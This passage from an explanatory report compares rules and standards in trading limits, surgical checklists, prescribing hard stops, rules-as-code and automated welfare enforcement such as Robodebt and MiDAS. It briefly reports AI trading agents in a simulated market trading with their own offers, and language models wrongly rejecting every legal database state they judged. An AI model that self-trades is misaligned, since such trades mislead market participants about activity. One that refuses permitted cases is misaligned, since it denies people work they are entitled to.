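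The experiment had only 24 people in each group. Seven of the 22 people analysed in the automatic group never set a limit, and their average disposition effect was also negative, which the automatic sales can't explain. So the size of the effect is uncertain, though the comparison with reminders fits the theory of time inconsistency well. A reminder would help a person who only forgot her plan, but it might not help one who no longer wants to follow it.

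Outside the laboratory, someone else's mistake can also trigger a stop-loss order. On the morning of Citigroup's error, prices dropped for only a few minutes. An investor whose order was set to sell after a 3% fall could have sold near the bottom because someone in London had used the wrong field. Participants in the experiment could buy the asset back at no cost, but in a real market this investor might have had to pay more.

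### Limits on AI trading agents

*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested such controls on two AI agents, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, in a simulated market. In one task the models were *market makers*, which offer to buy and to sell at the same time. They sometimes accepted their own earlier offers. Surveillance systems flag these self-trades because they can make a market look busier than it is.

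Without any controls, Sonnet did this in 10 of 30 sessions. Adding a sentence about proper conduct to its prompt reduced the number to 2. Code that rejected such orders necessarily reduced it to zero, so that result doesn't show whether the model had become more careful.

The code also reduced Sonnet's completed trading by about 15%. Only 16 of the 89 rejections were for Sonnet trading with itself, while 63 came from another rule, which limited the number of prices at which Sonnet could have offers open. A firm could see this in its log of rejections and loosen the second rule without changing the first. The reminder reduced Haiku's completed trading by about a fifth with no detectable benefit, and Haiku hardly ever traded with itself even without it.

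Many available trading agents lack basic limits. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, examined 26 AI systems for trading options. Of the 22 that can place orders, only 10 enforce a limit outside the model. None of the 26 checks its market data against a second source, and 17 can trade without a mandatory human step.

Options also show that a limit has to apply to the right quantity. Suppose an agent sells a put option, which obliges it to buy 100 shares at $100 each if the holder wishes, and buys another that lets it sell 100 shares at $95 each. If it receives a net $1 a share for the pair, it can lose at most (100 − 95 − 1) × 100 = $400. If it sells only the first option, for $1 a share, it can lose up to (100 − 1) × 100 = $9,900. A cap on the number of contracts sold would treat the two positions alike. Wang and Saxena recommend that systems calculate the maximum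 loss and enforce a limit on it before each trade, which 4 of the 22 do.

*Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes a more complete set of limits for an agent that bets on future events. Code outside the prompt caps each bet, the total of all open bets and the total on any one event. It also closes positions that have lost too much and stops new bets after a large overall loss. The agent still forecasts and chooses its bets, so it can be wrong as often as before, but the limits reduce how much money its errors can lose.

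### What carries over to other rules

Some of these lessons apply to almost any AI agent. An agent that answers customers' e-mails could have a cap on messages per hour, and one that pays suppliers could have a cap on total payments per day. As in the Knight case, the cap should come after the last program that can create an action, and it should stop the action instead of alerting someone. Tests should follow an action through the whole chain of systems. The PRA criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately, which couldn't reveal gaps between them.

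Trading is an unusually easy case for rule enforcement. Citigroup's mistaken basket was more than 7,000 times too large, so almost any limit on its total value could have caught it. A rule against revealing confidential information can't be checked against a numerical limit, so an enforcer has to read each message. A cap on messages would limit how many passwords an agent could reveal in an hour, but even one leaked password may do serious harm.

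Structured input can also differ from what the person entering it meant. The Citigroup order was complete and in the correct format, and the software carried out exactly what the trader had typed, so the error didn't come from a language model misreading text. A limit on the total would have stopped the order because it didn't depend on knowing what the trader meant. This is probably the best reason to use numerical limits alongside an AI system that interprets text.

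The evidence is also one-sided. Regulators investigate orders that should have been stopped, but rarely report on good orders that a control blocked. The Knight and Citigroup cases are therefore much better evidence of the danger of missing limits than of the harm done by strict ones. In trading, that harm may often be small, because someone who has mistyped an order can correct and resend it within seconds.

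## What do clinical checklists and prescribing blocks show?

If software wrongly blocks a prescription, a patient may go untreated for days, so medicine is a better field than trading for studying the harm that strict rules can do. Medical researchers have also run randomised trials of software that blocks prescriptions or warns about them. The surgical checklist is simpler and needs no software.

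### How a checklist binds a team

The World Health Organization (WHO) published its 19-item Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. As Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, describe it, the surgical team stops at three fixed points and confirms the items aloud:

| Pause | When | Examples of items |
|---|---|---|
| Sign in | Before the anaesthetic | The patient has confirmed who they are and what the operation is. The team knows about any allergy. |
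| Time out | Before the first cut | Everyone has given their name and role. The patient has had antibiotics within the past hour, or doesn't need them. |
| Sign out | Before the patient leaves the room | The counts of needles and sponges are complete. The label on any specimen is correct. |

Most of these items are rules, because each has a yes-or-no answer that a colleague can check. A few need judgement, such as the surgeon's review of the critical steps of the operation. The checklist can only make sure that this conversation takes place.

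The pauses are fixed, so nobody has to remember to check when they are in a hurry. Reading the items aloud lets a nurse who knows that the patient hasn't had antibiotics correct a surgeon who assumes otherwise. But the checklist can't stop an operation by itself. It works as a hard block only if someone in the room may refuse to continue and the hospital will support that refusal. If the surgeon can overrule the refusal, the checklist is a soft block. *Safety of surgery* (González Mariño, 2024) lists a flatter hierarchy in surgical teams among the checklist's aims.

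Surgical teams mostly need protection from forgetting and haste rather than from temptation, so a checklist could work without being a hard block.

### Does the surgical checklist save lives?

Haynes and colleagues tested the checklist in eight hospitals, in cities ranging from Toronto to Ifakara, Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. The share of patients who died in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. If the checklist caused the whole difference, it prevented about one death for every 140 operations.

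The study had no control group, so something else may have changed at the same time. Besides the checklist, each hospital had a local project leader, support from its management, training, and information about its own weak points. Even with this help, the share of patients who received all six basic safety steps that the researchers tracked rose only from 34% to 57%.

Later studies found much smaller effects. Qaiser, Noman and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, reviewed 13 studies, including these five:

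| Study | Patients before and after | Deaths before | Deaths after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals (Haynes, 2009) | 3,733 and 3,955 | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Ontario (Urbach, 2014) | 109,341 and 106,370 | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Auckland (Moore, 2021) | 9,475 and 10,589 | 4% | 3% |
| Chile (Lacassie, 2016) | 29,250 matched pairs | 0.82% | 0.65% |
| Switzerland (Lübbeke, 2013) | 609 and 1,818 | 4.3% | 5.8% |

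(The studies followed patients for different lengths of time, so only the change within each row is meaningful.)

The Ontario study is the largest of the five, and its fall in deaths was not statistically significant (P = 0.13). Complications hardly changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%. The checklist may still have had an effect, because with that P value the data are consistent with anything from a slight rise in deaths to a fall of about a fifth. But they rule out a fall of almost half, like the one in the eight hospitals.

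The original study took only about a year, so a gradual trend toward safer surgery could hardly explain why deaths halved. The later study did find signs of such a trend at Auckland City Hospital, one of the original eight, where patients' outcomes improved from 2004 to 2013, both before and after the checklist arrived.

Another possible explanation is that well-equipped hospitals have less to gain from a checklist. In the original study, the death rate fell from 2.1% to 1.0% in the poorer countries, while the fall from 0.9% to 0.6% in the richer ones was not significant. But complications fell significantly in the richer countries too, from 10.3% to 7.1%, so this explanation can't fully account for the result in Ontario.

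How teams use the checklist probably matters too. In a small American study in Qaiser and colleagues' review, 23.6% of earlier operations had an adverse event, compared with 15.9% after staff had taken team training and 8.2% when they also used a checklist. Half of the improvement therefore came with the training alone, although only 73 operations used the checklist.

Published studies may overstate the checklist's benefits. González Mariño examined three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. All three linked the checklist to fewer deaths and complications, but confidence in each was "critically low" on a standard quality assessment. Most of the underlying studies were observational, and hospitals that use checklists routinely may be better in other ways. Researchers may also have left disappointing results unpublished.

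The checklist probably helps somewhat when a team actually carries it out, but telling hospitals to adopt it probably achieves much less.

### Completing the form without making the check

Hospitals often judge their use of the surgical safety checklist by the completed forms. *Interventions to Improve Compliance to Surgical Safety Checklist Use* (Krstulović, Hrgović and colleagues, 2025) reports completion rates from a large hospital in Split, Croatia. In the first year, staff filled in an average of 78.3% of the items. This rose to 86.3% after a letter from the director, 92.0% after meetings with department heads, and 94.7% after an audit. The sign-out was the least complete of the checklist's three pauses throughout, though it rose from 70.2% to 87.7%.

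These figures show that management attention can get forms completed, but not whether anyone stopped and spoke, because the researchers read the forms afterwards and didn't watch the operations. Krstulović and colleagues cite earlier research in which staff often filled in the checklist after surgery. A form completed then could be perfect even if the checklist had done nothing to protect the patient.

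Software that only checks for empty boxes would have the same weakness. To enforce the checklist, an AI system would need evidence that the team paused, such as a recording of them reading out the items before the first cut.

Making a form compulsory can make the record worse. TechTarget, reporting on a 2018 review of hard stops by Powers and colleagues, describes a hospital system that forced doctors to complete a pain assessment. Many completed it the fastest way they could, even when this produced inaccurate and contradictory records. The software enforced the rule that doctors complete the form, but didn't ensure that they assessed the patient's pain, which was the rule's purpose.

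### A hard stop for a dangerous pair of drugs

Doctors in many hospitals order drugs through software that can check each prescription as they enter it. A *hard stop*, the medical name for a hard block, blocks the order unless the doctor takes a further step, such as calling the pharmacy.

The best-known trial of a prescribing block began in August 2006 at two hospitals in Philadelphia. It concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and an antibiotic, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole (Strom and Schinnar, 2011, *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*). Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists already phoned doctors who prescribed the two together, but some doctors went ahead anyway.

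The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to this existing practice or to a new pop-up window. The window displayed a warning that the combination was "completely prohibited" except when the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. Clinicians could get past it by calling the pharmacist or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. They entered that reason only seven times. Because of these exceptions, the researchers called the window a "nearly" hard stop.

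The block strongly affected prescribing. A response counted as successful if the clinician didn't order the drug again within 10 minutes. This happened after 57% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 cases in the control group that would have triggered one. The success rate was highest in the first three months and then declined, but the groups still differed at the end.

However, the block delayed treatment for four patients. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and two went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three. The fourth, who was critically ill, didn't receive the antibiotic as a preventive treatment. The pop-up had an exception for one preventive use, which may have been meant for cases like this.

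The researchers found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the university's ethics board considered the delays serious enough to end the trial early, after about six months. Before the trial, the board had been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether withholding the alert from the control group was ethical.

The alerts in this group concerned only 52 patients, so four delays amount to about one for every 13 patients. The main measure of success also couldn't distinguish a good block from a bad one. It would have counted a block as a success whenever the doctor didn't reorder the antibiotic within 10 minutes, even if the patient urgently needed it.

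We can't conclude that the block did more harm than good. Strom and Schinnar point out that this would require a further review of medical records to find out how many patients were harmed by taking both drugs. In terms of the test for exceptions, the trial showed some of the harm from refusing sound requests, but not the harm from granting unsound ones.

The HCPLive article *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good* reports Strom's view that hospitals should use hard stops "extremely judiciously", where there is no alternative. His example is prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects, to a pregnant woman. Almost no request for an exception to that rule would be sound, so a strict block does little harm. The rule about warfarin and the antibiotic was different because some patients needed both.

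### Other hard stops

The Strom trial may make hard stops look worse than they are. According to TechTarget, hard stops improved the intended outcome in 11 of 15 studies in the review by Powers and colleagues. They also did better than soft stops in three of the four studies that compared the two. Doctors accepted hard stops more readily when the designers had involved users, revised the system several times and responded quickly to complaints.

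A hard stop can also end a treatment already under way. Two Australian hospitals set their software to cancel certain antibiotics after five days unless a doctor renewed them or turned the limit off. *"Antibiotic hardstop" on electronic prescribing* (Galimam, Panozzo and colleagues, 2022) compared 100 patients from before the change with 100 from afterwards. The average length of treatment fell by about two days.

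The limit took effect for 34 of the later patients. Doctors deliberately stopped the antibiotic for 12 of them, switched 10 from a drip to tablets, and continued treatment for another 10. The remaining two missed 24 and 48 hours of treatment by accident, with no recorded harm. A weekend with fewer staff and a computer failure contributed to these lapses. (The hospitals introduced electronic prescribing at the same time, so the limit may not have caused the whole reduction.)

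This design changes the default, as a stop-loss order does. The antibiotic stops unless a doctor acts, so the system is safe only when a doctor is available. Galimam and colleagues suggest automatically creating a task for the team before the limit takes effect, especially at weekends. This would keep the deadline but make an accidental lapse less likely.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

Most prescribing software gives warnings that a doctor can dismiss, and doctors dismiss most of them. Even an accurate system can have this problem, and a simple calculation shows why.

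Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 prescriptions are dangerous. The software has a *sensitivity* of 90%, which means that it flags 90% of the dangerous ones, and a *specificity* of 90%, which means that it correctly leaves 90% of the safe ones alone:

- Of the 10 dangerous prescriptions, it flags 9 and misses 1.
- Of the 990 safe prescriptions, it flags 99 and passes 891.

The doctors therefore see 108 alerts, of which 9 (one in twelve) are right. As in the PolicyGuard example, most alerts are wrong because the cases they are meant to catch are rare.

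The share of alerts that are right is called the *positive predictive value*. Here is how it would change if the hospital improved different parts of the system:

| For every 1,000 prescriptions | True alerts | False alerts | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| Sensitivity rises to 100% | 10 | 99 | 9% |
| Specificity rises to 99% | 9 | about 10 | 48% |
| Hospital checks only a group in which 10% are dangerous | 90 | 90 | 50% |

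Catching every dangerous prescription hardly changes the share of alerts that are correct. Reducing false alarms or checking only higher-risk patients raises that share far more.

*Quality of Decision Support in Computerized Provider Order Entry* (Carli, 2018), a review of the research, reports values from 8% to 83% for real systems, mostly between 20% and 40%. The best results came from systems that took account of the patient's other illnesses or laboratory tests. For example, a warning that a drug can damage the kidneys will be right more often if it appears only for patients whose blood tests show a kidney problem.

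### Alert fatigue

People who see too many unhelpful warnings tend to ignore the important ones too, which is called *alert fatigue*. In the example, a doctor who closed every alert without reading it would be right 11 times out of 12. At 20 seconds each, reading all 108 alerts would take 36 minutes, or four minutes for each dangerous prescription found. That is worthwhile for the hospital, but a busy doctor mostly experiences the alerts as pointless interruptions.

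Carli cites research in which doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. In a Taiwanese study of more than a million prescriptions, they overrode 91.5% of roughly 11,000 warnings about drug interactions. A rate this high doesn't prove that doctors were careless, since a perfect doctor in the example would override 99 of the 108 alerts, or about 92%.

A doctor's override rate doesn't show whether she overrides the right alerts. A perfect doctor who acts on all nine true alerts and overrides the rest has an override rate of 92%. A tired doctor who acts on nine alerts effectively at random has the same rate, but on average she acts on fewer than one of the true ones. A hospital that wants to detect alert fatigue therefore has to review the overridden prescriptions themselves. According to Carli, doctors also override alerts because of confusing screens, lack of time and disagreement with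 the guideline.

A hard stop would solve the problem of ignored alerts, but it would also hold up 99 safe prescriptions to stop 9 dangerous ones. By the test for exceptions, refusing all 108 is better than allowing them all only if allowing a dangerous prescription does more than 11 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. Some drug combinations meet that condition, but a hospital that used hard stops for every possible interaction would delay a lot of good treatment.

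### Do warnings help anyway?

Warnings can do some good even if doctors often ignore them. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies, and 58 of them (84%) found that alerts improved prescribing. But most of the studies failed to meet the review's quality criteria, and the better-designed ones found improvement less often. Alerts improved prescribing in 8 of the 13 randomised trials, compared with 50 of the 56 studies without randomisation.

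Few studies reported on patients' outcomes. Of the 11 that did, seven found a benefit, such as fewer falls or shorter hospital stays. One found a rise in infections after surgery, and another was the Strom trial.

*Meta-analysis of randomized controlled trials of electronic health interventions* (Colin, Octaviany and colleagues, 2025) pooled only randomised trials and found that electronic tools reduced medication errors by 15%. Broader decision support, such as software that calculates an insulin dose, reduced errors by 20%. Plain alerts reduced them by only 3%, which was not significant. However, Colin and colleagues had removed three trials with unusual results, which left only one trial of a plain alert.

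*Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review for the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, rated the evidence that these systems reduce medication errors as moderate and the evidence that they reduce harm to patients as low. It found the net benefit hard to estimate because studies generally measured either benefits or harms, but not both. The Strom trial is valuable partly because its researchers looked for both from the start.

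Doctors still override carefully designed alerts. In *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*, Smith, Lanham and colleagues (2024) developed alerts for two blood thinners together with the doctors who would see them, and included only rules on which experts clearly agreed. Doctors left the prescription unchanged in 160 of 243 cases (66%).

In 16 of the 243 cases (6.6%), the alert was false because the software couldn't read part of the prescription. For example, a doctor might select a tablet strength from a menu and type "take a half-tablet twice daily", but the software would read only the strength. A language model could probably read that instruction and pass the correct dose to the same coded rule, which would reduce false alarms.

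### AI as a background check

Other systems give the model a much larger role. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult that reviews each visit as it happens. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) tested a version that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model.

Whenever a clinician finishes an important part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines, the software sends the record so far to the model, which returns one of three colours. Green means that the model found no concern. Yellow means a moderate concern, which the clinician can choose whether to read. Red is a soft block. It opens a window that she must acknowledge before continuing, but she can leave her decision unchanged.

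Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of its clinicians in 15 clinics, and the study covered almost 40,000 visits in early 2025. Independent doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of these clinicians' patients were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other clinicians' patients. This difference was not statistically significant.

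Errors were much more common in Penda's clinics than in the prescribing example. The tool prevented a diagnostic error in about one of every 18 visits. If that was a 16% reduction, the raters must have found such errors in about a third of visits without the tool. At that rate, a check with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would be right in about 82% of its alerts, compared with 8% in the prescribing example. The same tool might be far more annoying in a clinic where errors are rare.

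Even so, the alerts achieved little by themselves. Penda measured how often a visit ended with a red alert unresolved, and ran the software silently for clinicians without the tool as a comparison. In the first month, the rate was only slightly lower for clinicians who saw the alerts, although Penda judged the red alerts to be generally good. The rate fell substantially after Penda coached clinicians, appointed enthusiastic colleagues at each clinic to promote the tool, and told clinicians how they compared with their peers. Like the surgical checklist, the tool seems to need active support from management.

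The share of visits that triggered any red alert also fell, from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians had learned to avoid mistakes. The clinicians may also have learned what to write to avoid an alert, especially once Penda was tracking their scores. The raters saw only the written records, so they couldn't fully separate better care from better notes. OpenAI funded the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis.

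### Does AI Consult enforce rules?

AI Consult enforces some rules. For instance, Penda gave the model examples so that missing vital signs, such as temperature and blood pressure, would trigger a red alert. An ordinary program could check that rule by looking for empty fields.

Mostly, though, the model uses a summary of clinical guidelines and examples of each colour to assess whether the diagnosis fits the patient and how serious any problem is. No written rule settles those questions, so the model acts mainly as a forecaster. The fall in errors is evidence for AI advice with a soft block, but only weak evidence for AI that enforces rules.

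Penda's earlier software was much closer to a rule enforcer. From 2019 it used fixed decision trees, without AI, to remind clinicians of the guidelines for some common conditions. Within a year, adherence to those guidelines rose from the national level of 40% to over 90%, though Penda was also making other improvements at the time. The decision trees worked well for the conditions they covered, but clinicians still made many mistakes in taking histories, diagnosing patients and managing their care. Penda couldn't write a rule for every situation its clinicians faced, so it turned to a language model.

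## What happens when laws and company rules are applied by machine?

Legislators can't write a rule for every situation, and they usually leave the gaps for officials and judges to fill. When software applies a law, someone, often a programmer, has to fill those gaps before the first case arrives. Projects that turn laws into a form computers can run are usually called *rules as code*.

### What detail costs

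Kaplow argues that rules usually cost more to write than standards, while standards cost more to apply, because everyone who acts under a standard has to work out what it requires. Suppose that a rule costs $50,000 to write and $1 to apply to each case, while a standard costs $5,000 to write and $10 to apply. The rule is cheaper overall if there are more than

(50,000 − 5,000) / (10 − 1) = 5,000 cases

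AI can shift this balance either way. If a language model cuts the cost of writing the rule to $14,000, the rule pays off after 1,000 cases, so detailed rules become worthwhile for rarer situations. But if a model can apply the standard for $2 a case, the rule pays off only after 45,000 cases.

Kaplow also expects people to follow a rule more often when they can easily find out what it requires. Software can help them find out. According to *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026), people and businesses in the Netherlands already use hand-made decision models to comply with environmental regulations. Translating a law into formal rules can also expose mistakes in it. In *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025), GPT-4o struggled to find an inconsistency in US tax law without an expert's guidance, but it was useful for turning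 the law into rules that a logic program could check.

Casey and Niblett (2015), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, expect technology to make the choice between rules and standards unnecessary. Lawmakers would set a goal, and machines would translate it into *micro-directives*, simple commands for every possible situation. For example, a driver might see "at most 43 km/h" on her dashboard, a limit adjusted for the rain and traffic. She would have the certainty of a rule, but the limit would suit the conditions better than a fixed one.

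However, a machine that derives a speed limit of 43 km/h from the goal of safe roads is setting the rule itself. It is a decision-maker, although it announces its decisions early enough that they look like rules. Anyone can check whether a driver exceeded the limit, but it is much harder to check whether the limit was right.

### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

Even an ordinary speed limit leaves choices to the programmer. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Shay and colleagues gave 52 programmers a car's speed readings from an hour-long commute and asked each to write a program that issued tickets. According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, the programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit.

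Speeding laws are written for a police officer or camera that sees a car briefly, so they don't specify whether ten minutes above the limit is one offence or many. A program that applied the law literally to one reading per second would issue 600 tickets. The programmers also had to decide whether to allow the driver to go slightly over the limit, which mattered because the car sometimes did so on hills even with its cruise control set correctly.

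Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that the researchers then asked the programmers if they would want to drive on roads with their own programs in charge. All but one said no, and the one who said yes wanted a secret exception for herself.

*Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) tested a more complicated text. Fifteen teams built web tools to advise people on a section of the US Bankruptcy Code that lists debts bankruptcy doesn't cancel, such as child support and debts from fraud. The list also includes student loans, unless repaying them would cause "undue hardship", which courts interpret in two different ways.

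Only two of the 15 tools gave correct and complete advice about someone with several kinds of debt, although courts agree on that part of the law. Some tools stopped asking questions once a user mentioned child support, so they never told her about possible relief from her student loans. Several teams thought that a fraudster could escape a debt by taking out a student loan. One programmer said that this didn't seem right but seemed to follow from the text.

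Six of the teams included a law student, but only one of those six built a correct tool. The law students generally understood the statute, but problems arose when they passed it on in outlines and flowcharts that left some cases open, and half of them took no part in testing the result. In the successful team, the law student learned how the code worked and wrote instructions that resembled code.

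The law students noticed that "undue hardship" was vague, while none of the programmers working without a law student did. But five of the six mixed teams then coded a strict version of the courts' tests to get questions that a computer could handle, which made their tools harsher than the law.

The participants were students who had at most five hours, so an experienced tax-software company would probably do better. Still, government agencies can have the same problem handing work over. *Catala* (2021), which presents a programming language for statutes, reports that lawyers in French agencies write a specification that programmers turn into code, often without looking at the statute. It recommends that lawyers and programmers work together on a document that places each passage of law beside its code.

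### Language models as translators

Language models can now translate some legal texts very accurately. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, had models turn US tax forms and their instructions into code. They tested the code on returns that accountants had prepared independently, and compared it with models that calculated the returns themselves. This is the share of returns for 2025 that were entirely correct:

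| Model | Calculates alone | With web search | First draft of code | Code after the better repair method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% | 95% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 52.5% | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 55% | 92.5% |

To repair a draft, the system ran it on other sample returns and had the model correct the code where the results were wrong. The percentages suggest that the researchers scored the code on about 40 returns and the models alone on about 50, so small differences mean little. The savings could be large, since the US government's free filing system cost at least $16 million and took more than two years to build.

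Code with a perfect score can still be wrong, because the test returns exercised only about 73% of the branches in the forms. Han and colleagues also compared 50 of Opus 5.5's functions with reference code. They proved 43 equivalent and found inputs on which the other seven gave different answers. The model's code was wrong in six of these cases. In the seventh, the reference code was wrong because it gave some widowed taxpayers a figure of $400,000 instead of $200,000.

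Models that apply rules directly can also wrongly reject many things the rules allow. In *Statistically Indistinguishable, Operationally Distinct* (2026), models received a database's rules and judged whether 100 database states were legal. GPT-5.5 rejected all 50 legal states, and Kimi K2.6 accepted only two of them. Fixed checks compiled from the same rules got every case right.

Tax forms are fairly easy for machines to apply because officials have already settled most questions of interpretation in line-by-line instructions. Statutes leave more of these questions open. In *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, Bae (2026) had models write rules for whether a listed Korean company counted as a small or medium enterprise in a given year. Given the right provisions, Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote rules that matched Bae's own reading of the law in 98.9% of cases, but matched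 the companies' disclosures in only 89.0%.

Bae's own rule matched the disclosures in 89.1% of cases, so the model didn't cause most of this gap. Some of it comes from facts the rule leaves out, such as ownership links between companies, and some may come from mistakes in the disclosures.

Part of the gap also comes from an unsettled legal question. When Korea introduced a new size test in 2015, companies that had qualified under the old one kept their status until 31 March 2018. The law is unclear on whether those that were still too large then received a further three-year grace period. The two readings gave different answers in 189 cases, and the disclosures matched the stricter reading in 130 of them. No court has decided the question, yet a test based on one person's reading would mark a model right or wrong according to that reading.

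Such disagreements can be found before the software goes into use. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) compared nine versions, written by language models, of ten EU provisions, using a program that searches for cases where two versions give different results. Some of these cases reflected real controversies among legal scholars. An agency could have a lawyer settle such cases and record the answers.

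People who code a law also do better if they agree on its terms first. In an Australian experiment that Bae cites, three legally trained people independently coded parts of the Copyright Act. Their code was only about 4% similar on average, but this rose to 58% the following week, after they had agreed on key terms. (They coded different sections in the second week, which may explain some of the improvement.)

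### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme applied a real welfare rule to invented income figures. Welfare payments depend on how much a person earns each fortnight. From 2015, the government compared the income people had reported with the tax office's record of their yearly income. If the figures didn't match and the person didn't provide further evidence, the system could divide the yearly income evenly between fortnights (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, *Report*, 2023).

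Someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights. She reports everything correctly. The system divides her A$26,000 by 26, calculates that she earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, and issues a demand for her to repay benefits she was entitled to.

Software that knew a recipient's fortnightly pay could have applied the income test correctly. The fault was in inferring that pay from an average, which is especially unreliable for people with irregular work, who often need benefits. The scheme also made recipients disprove the result, sometimes with payslips several years old. Escher and colleagues cite research that attributes the design to a wish to be "tough on welfare" and save money.

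People could request an internal review and then go to a tribunal. From 2017, some tribunal members ruled that averaging couldn't prove a debt. The government didn't appeal these rulings, but it kept using averaging for other people's debts. The rulings weren't public, so most of those people didn't hear of them.

The government's own lawyers questioned the plan in 2014, but the government did not concede in the Federal Court until November 2019. By then it had raised hundreds of thousands of wrongful debts, and a class action led to a settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion.

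### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency began using software called MiDAS in October 2013 to automate accusations of fraud. When the software found a difference between what a claimant and an employer had reported, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. The plaintiffs in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals case, alleged that the software treated a failure to reply within ten days as fraud. Claimants could have to repay the disputed benefits and also pay a penalty of four times that amount.

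Fraud requires intent, which neither conflicting records nor an unanswered questionnaire can establish. MiDAS also averaged income much as Robodebt did, but over a quarter instead of a year. The agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the software had made without human involvement and found that about 93% were wrong.

Claimants had 30 days to appeal, but many notices went to online accounts that people no longer checked after their benefits ended. Some learned of the accusation only when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages. Michigan agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

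MiDAS in effect enforced a rule that no reply within ten days meant fraud, but no legislature had passed that rule, and applying it consistently multiplied the errors. MiDAS treated a missing reply as proof of guilt, much as Citigroup's software treated a missing price as harmless. A safer system would have recorded the claimant's intent as unknown and referred the case to an official.

Formal logic makes this easier. *Know Your Limits* (2026) found that a logic program working on legal texts returns "unknown" for lack of information more often than a language model does. But this helps only if the agency doesn't then add a rule that treats "unknown" as "guilty".

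### Screening customers and payments

Banks use similar software to comply with sanctions laws, which forbid them to deal with people on a government list. The software compares customers' names with the list and holds a payment if it finds a match. The ban is a rule, but deciding whether a customer is the person on the list requires an inference. A name can have several spellings, so the software has to flag near matches, and many people share names, so even an exact match may be the wrong person. A date of birth or passport number can often settle the question.

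Money-laundering law combines rules and standards. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, which is a rule. Someone could avoid it by making several deposits of $9,000, so Congress made it a crime to split deposits to avoid a report. Proving this crime requires evidence of the person's purpose. Banks must also report transactions they have reason to suspect, which is a standard.

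Most alerts don't lead to a report. *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, found that 19 American financial institutions reviewed about 16 million alerts in one year and filed about 640,000 reports of suspicious activity, or one report for every 25 alerts. That suggests a false-positive rate of about 96%, but the estimate is rough because one report can cover several alerts and reviewers sometimes dismiss real crimes. At the median institution, about 4% of the reports led to a follow-up from law enforcement. The share of false alerts is probably even higher in sanctions screening, because very few customers are on a sanctions list.

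Banks want AI to review alerts because of these numbers. A model could read a customer's file and flag that he is 30 years younger than the man on the list, which a reviewer could check in seconds. It is riskier to let a model dismiss alerts because they resemble ones that reviewers dismissed before, since it may learn the reviewers' mistakes.

In a joint statement in 2018, five American regulators encouraged banks to test AI for detecting money laundering, and said that an unsuccessful pilot wouldn't in itself lead to criticism. Banks still have to meet their legal duties.

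*Regulation (EU) 2024/1624*, which mostly applies from July 2027, lets firms use AI in these decisions, but a human must be meaningfully involved in any decision to accept or refuse a customer. The customer can also request an explanation and challenge the decision. These rights don't cover reports of suspicious activity, because telling a suspect about a report could ruin an investigation. An innocent customer may never find out what the bank suspects, which makes the bank's mistakes harder to correct than a wrong tax calculation.

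### Is perfect enforcement a harm?

Some people would object even to software that applied a law without any errors, because many laws work tolerably well only when officials don't enforce them every time. At the conference where they presented the speed-limit experiment, Woodrow Hartzog and Gregory Conti argued that imperfect enforcement leaves room for healthy discretion and flexibility, Robohub reports.

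Automating enforcement can make a law much harsher without any vote in the legislature. If a speeding fine is $150 and the police catch one offence in 500, the average fine per offence is 30 cents. If every offence were automatically reported by the car, the average would be $150, or 500 times as much. A government that automates enforcement should therefore reconsider the penalty as well.

Hartzog considered perfect prevention even worse than perfect enforcement. A driver who speeds to get an injured child to hospital can explain herself afterwards, and a court can excuse her. If her car can't exceed the limit, she can't speed even when a court would excuse it. Automatic copyright filters on sites like YouTube cause a milder version of this problem when they remove legitimate videos. The law professor Harry Surden concluded from this that appealing a removal should be as easy as getting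 something removed.

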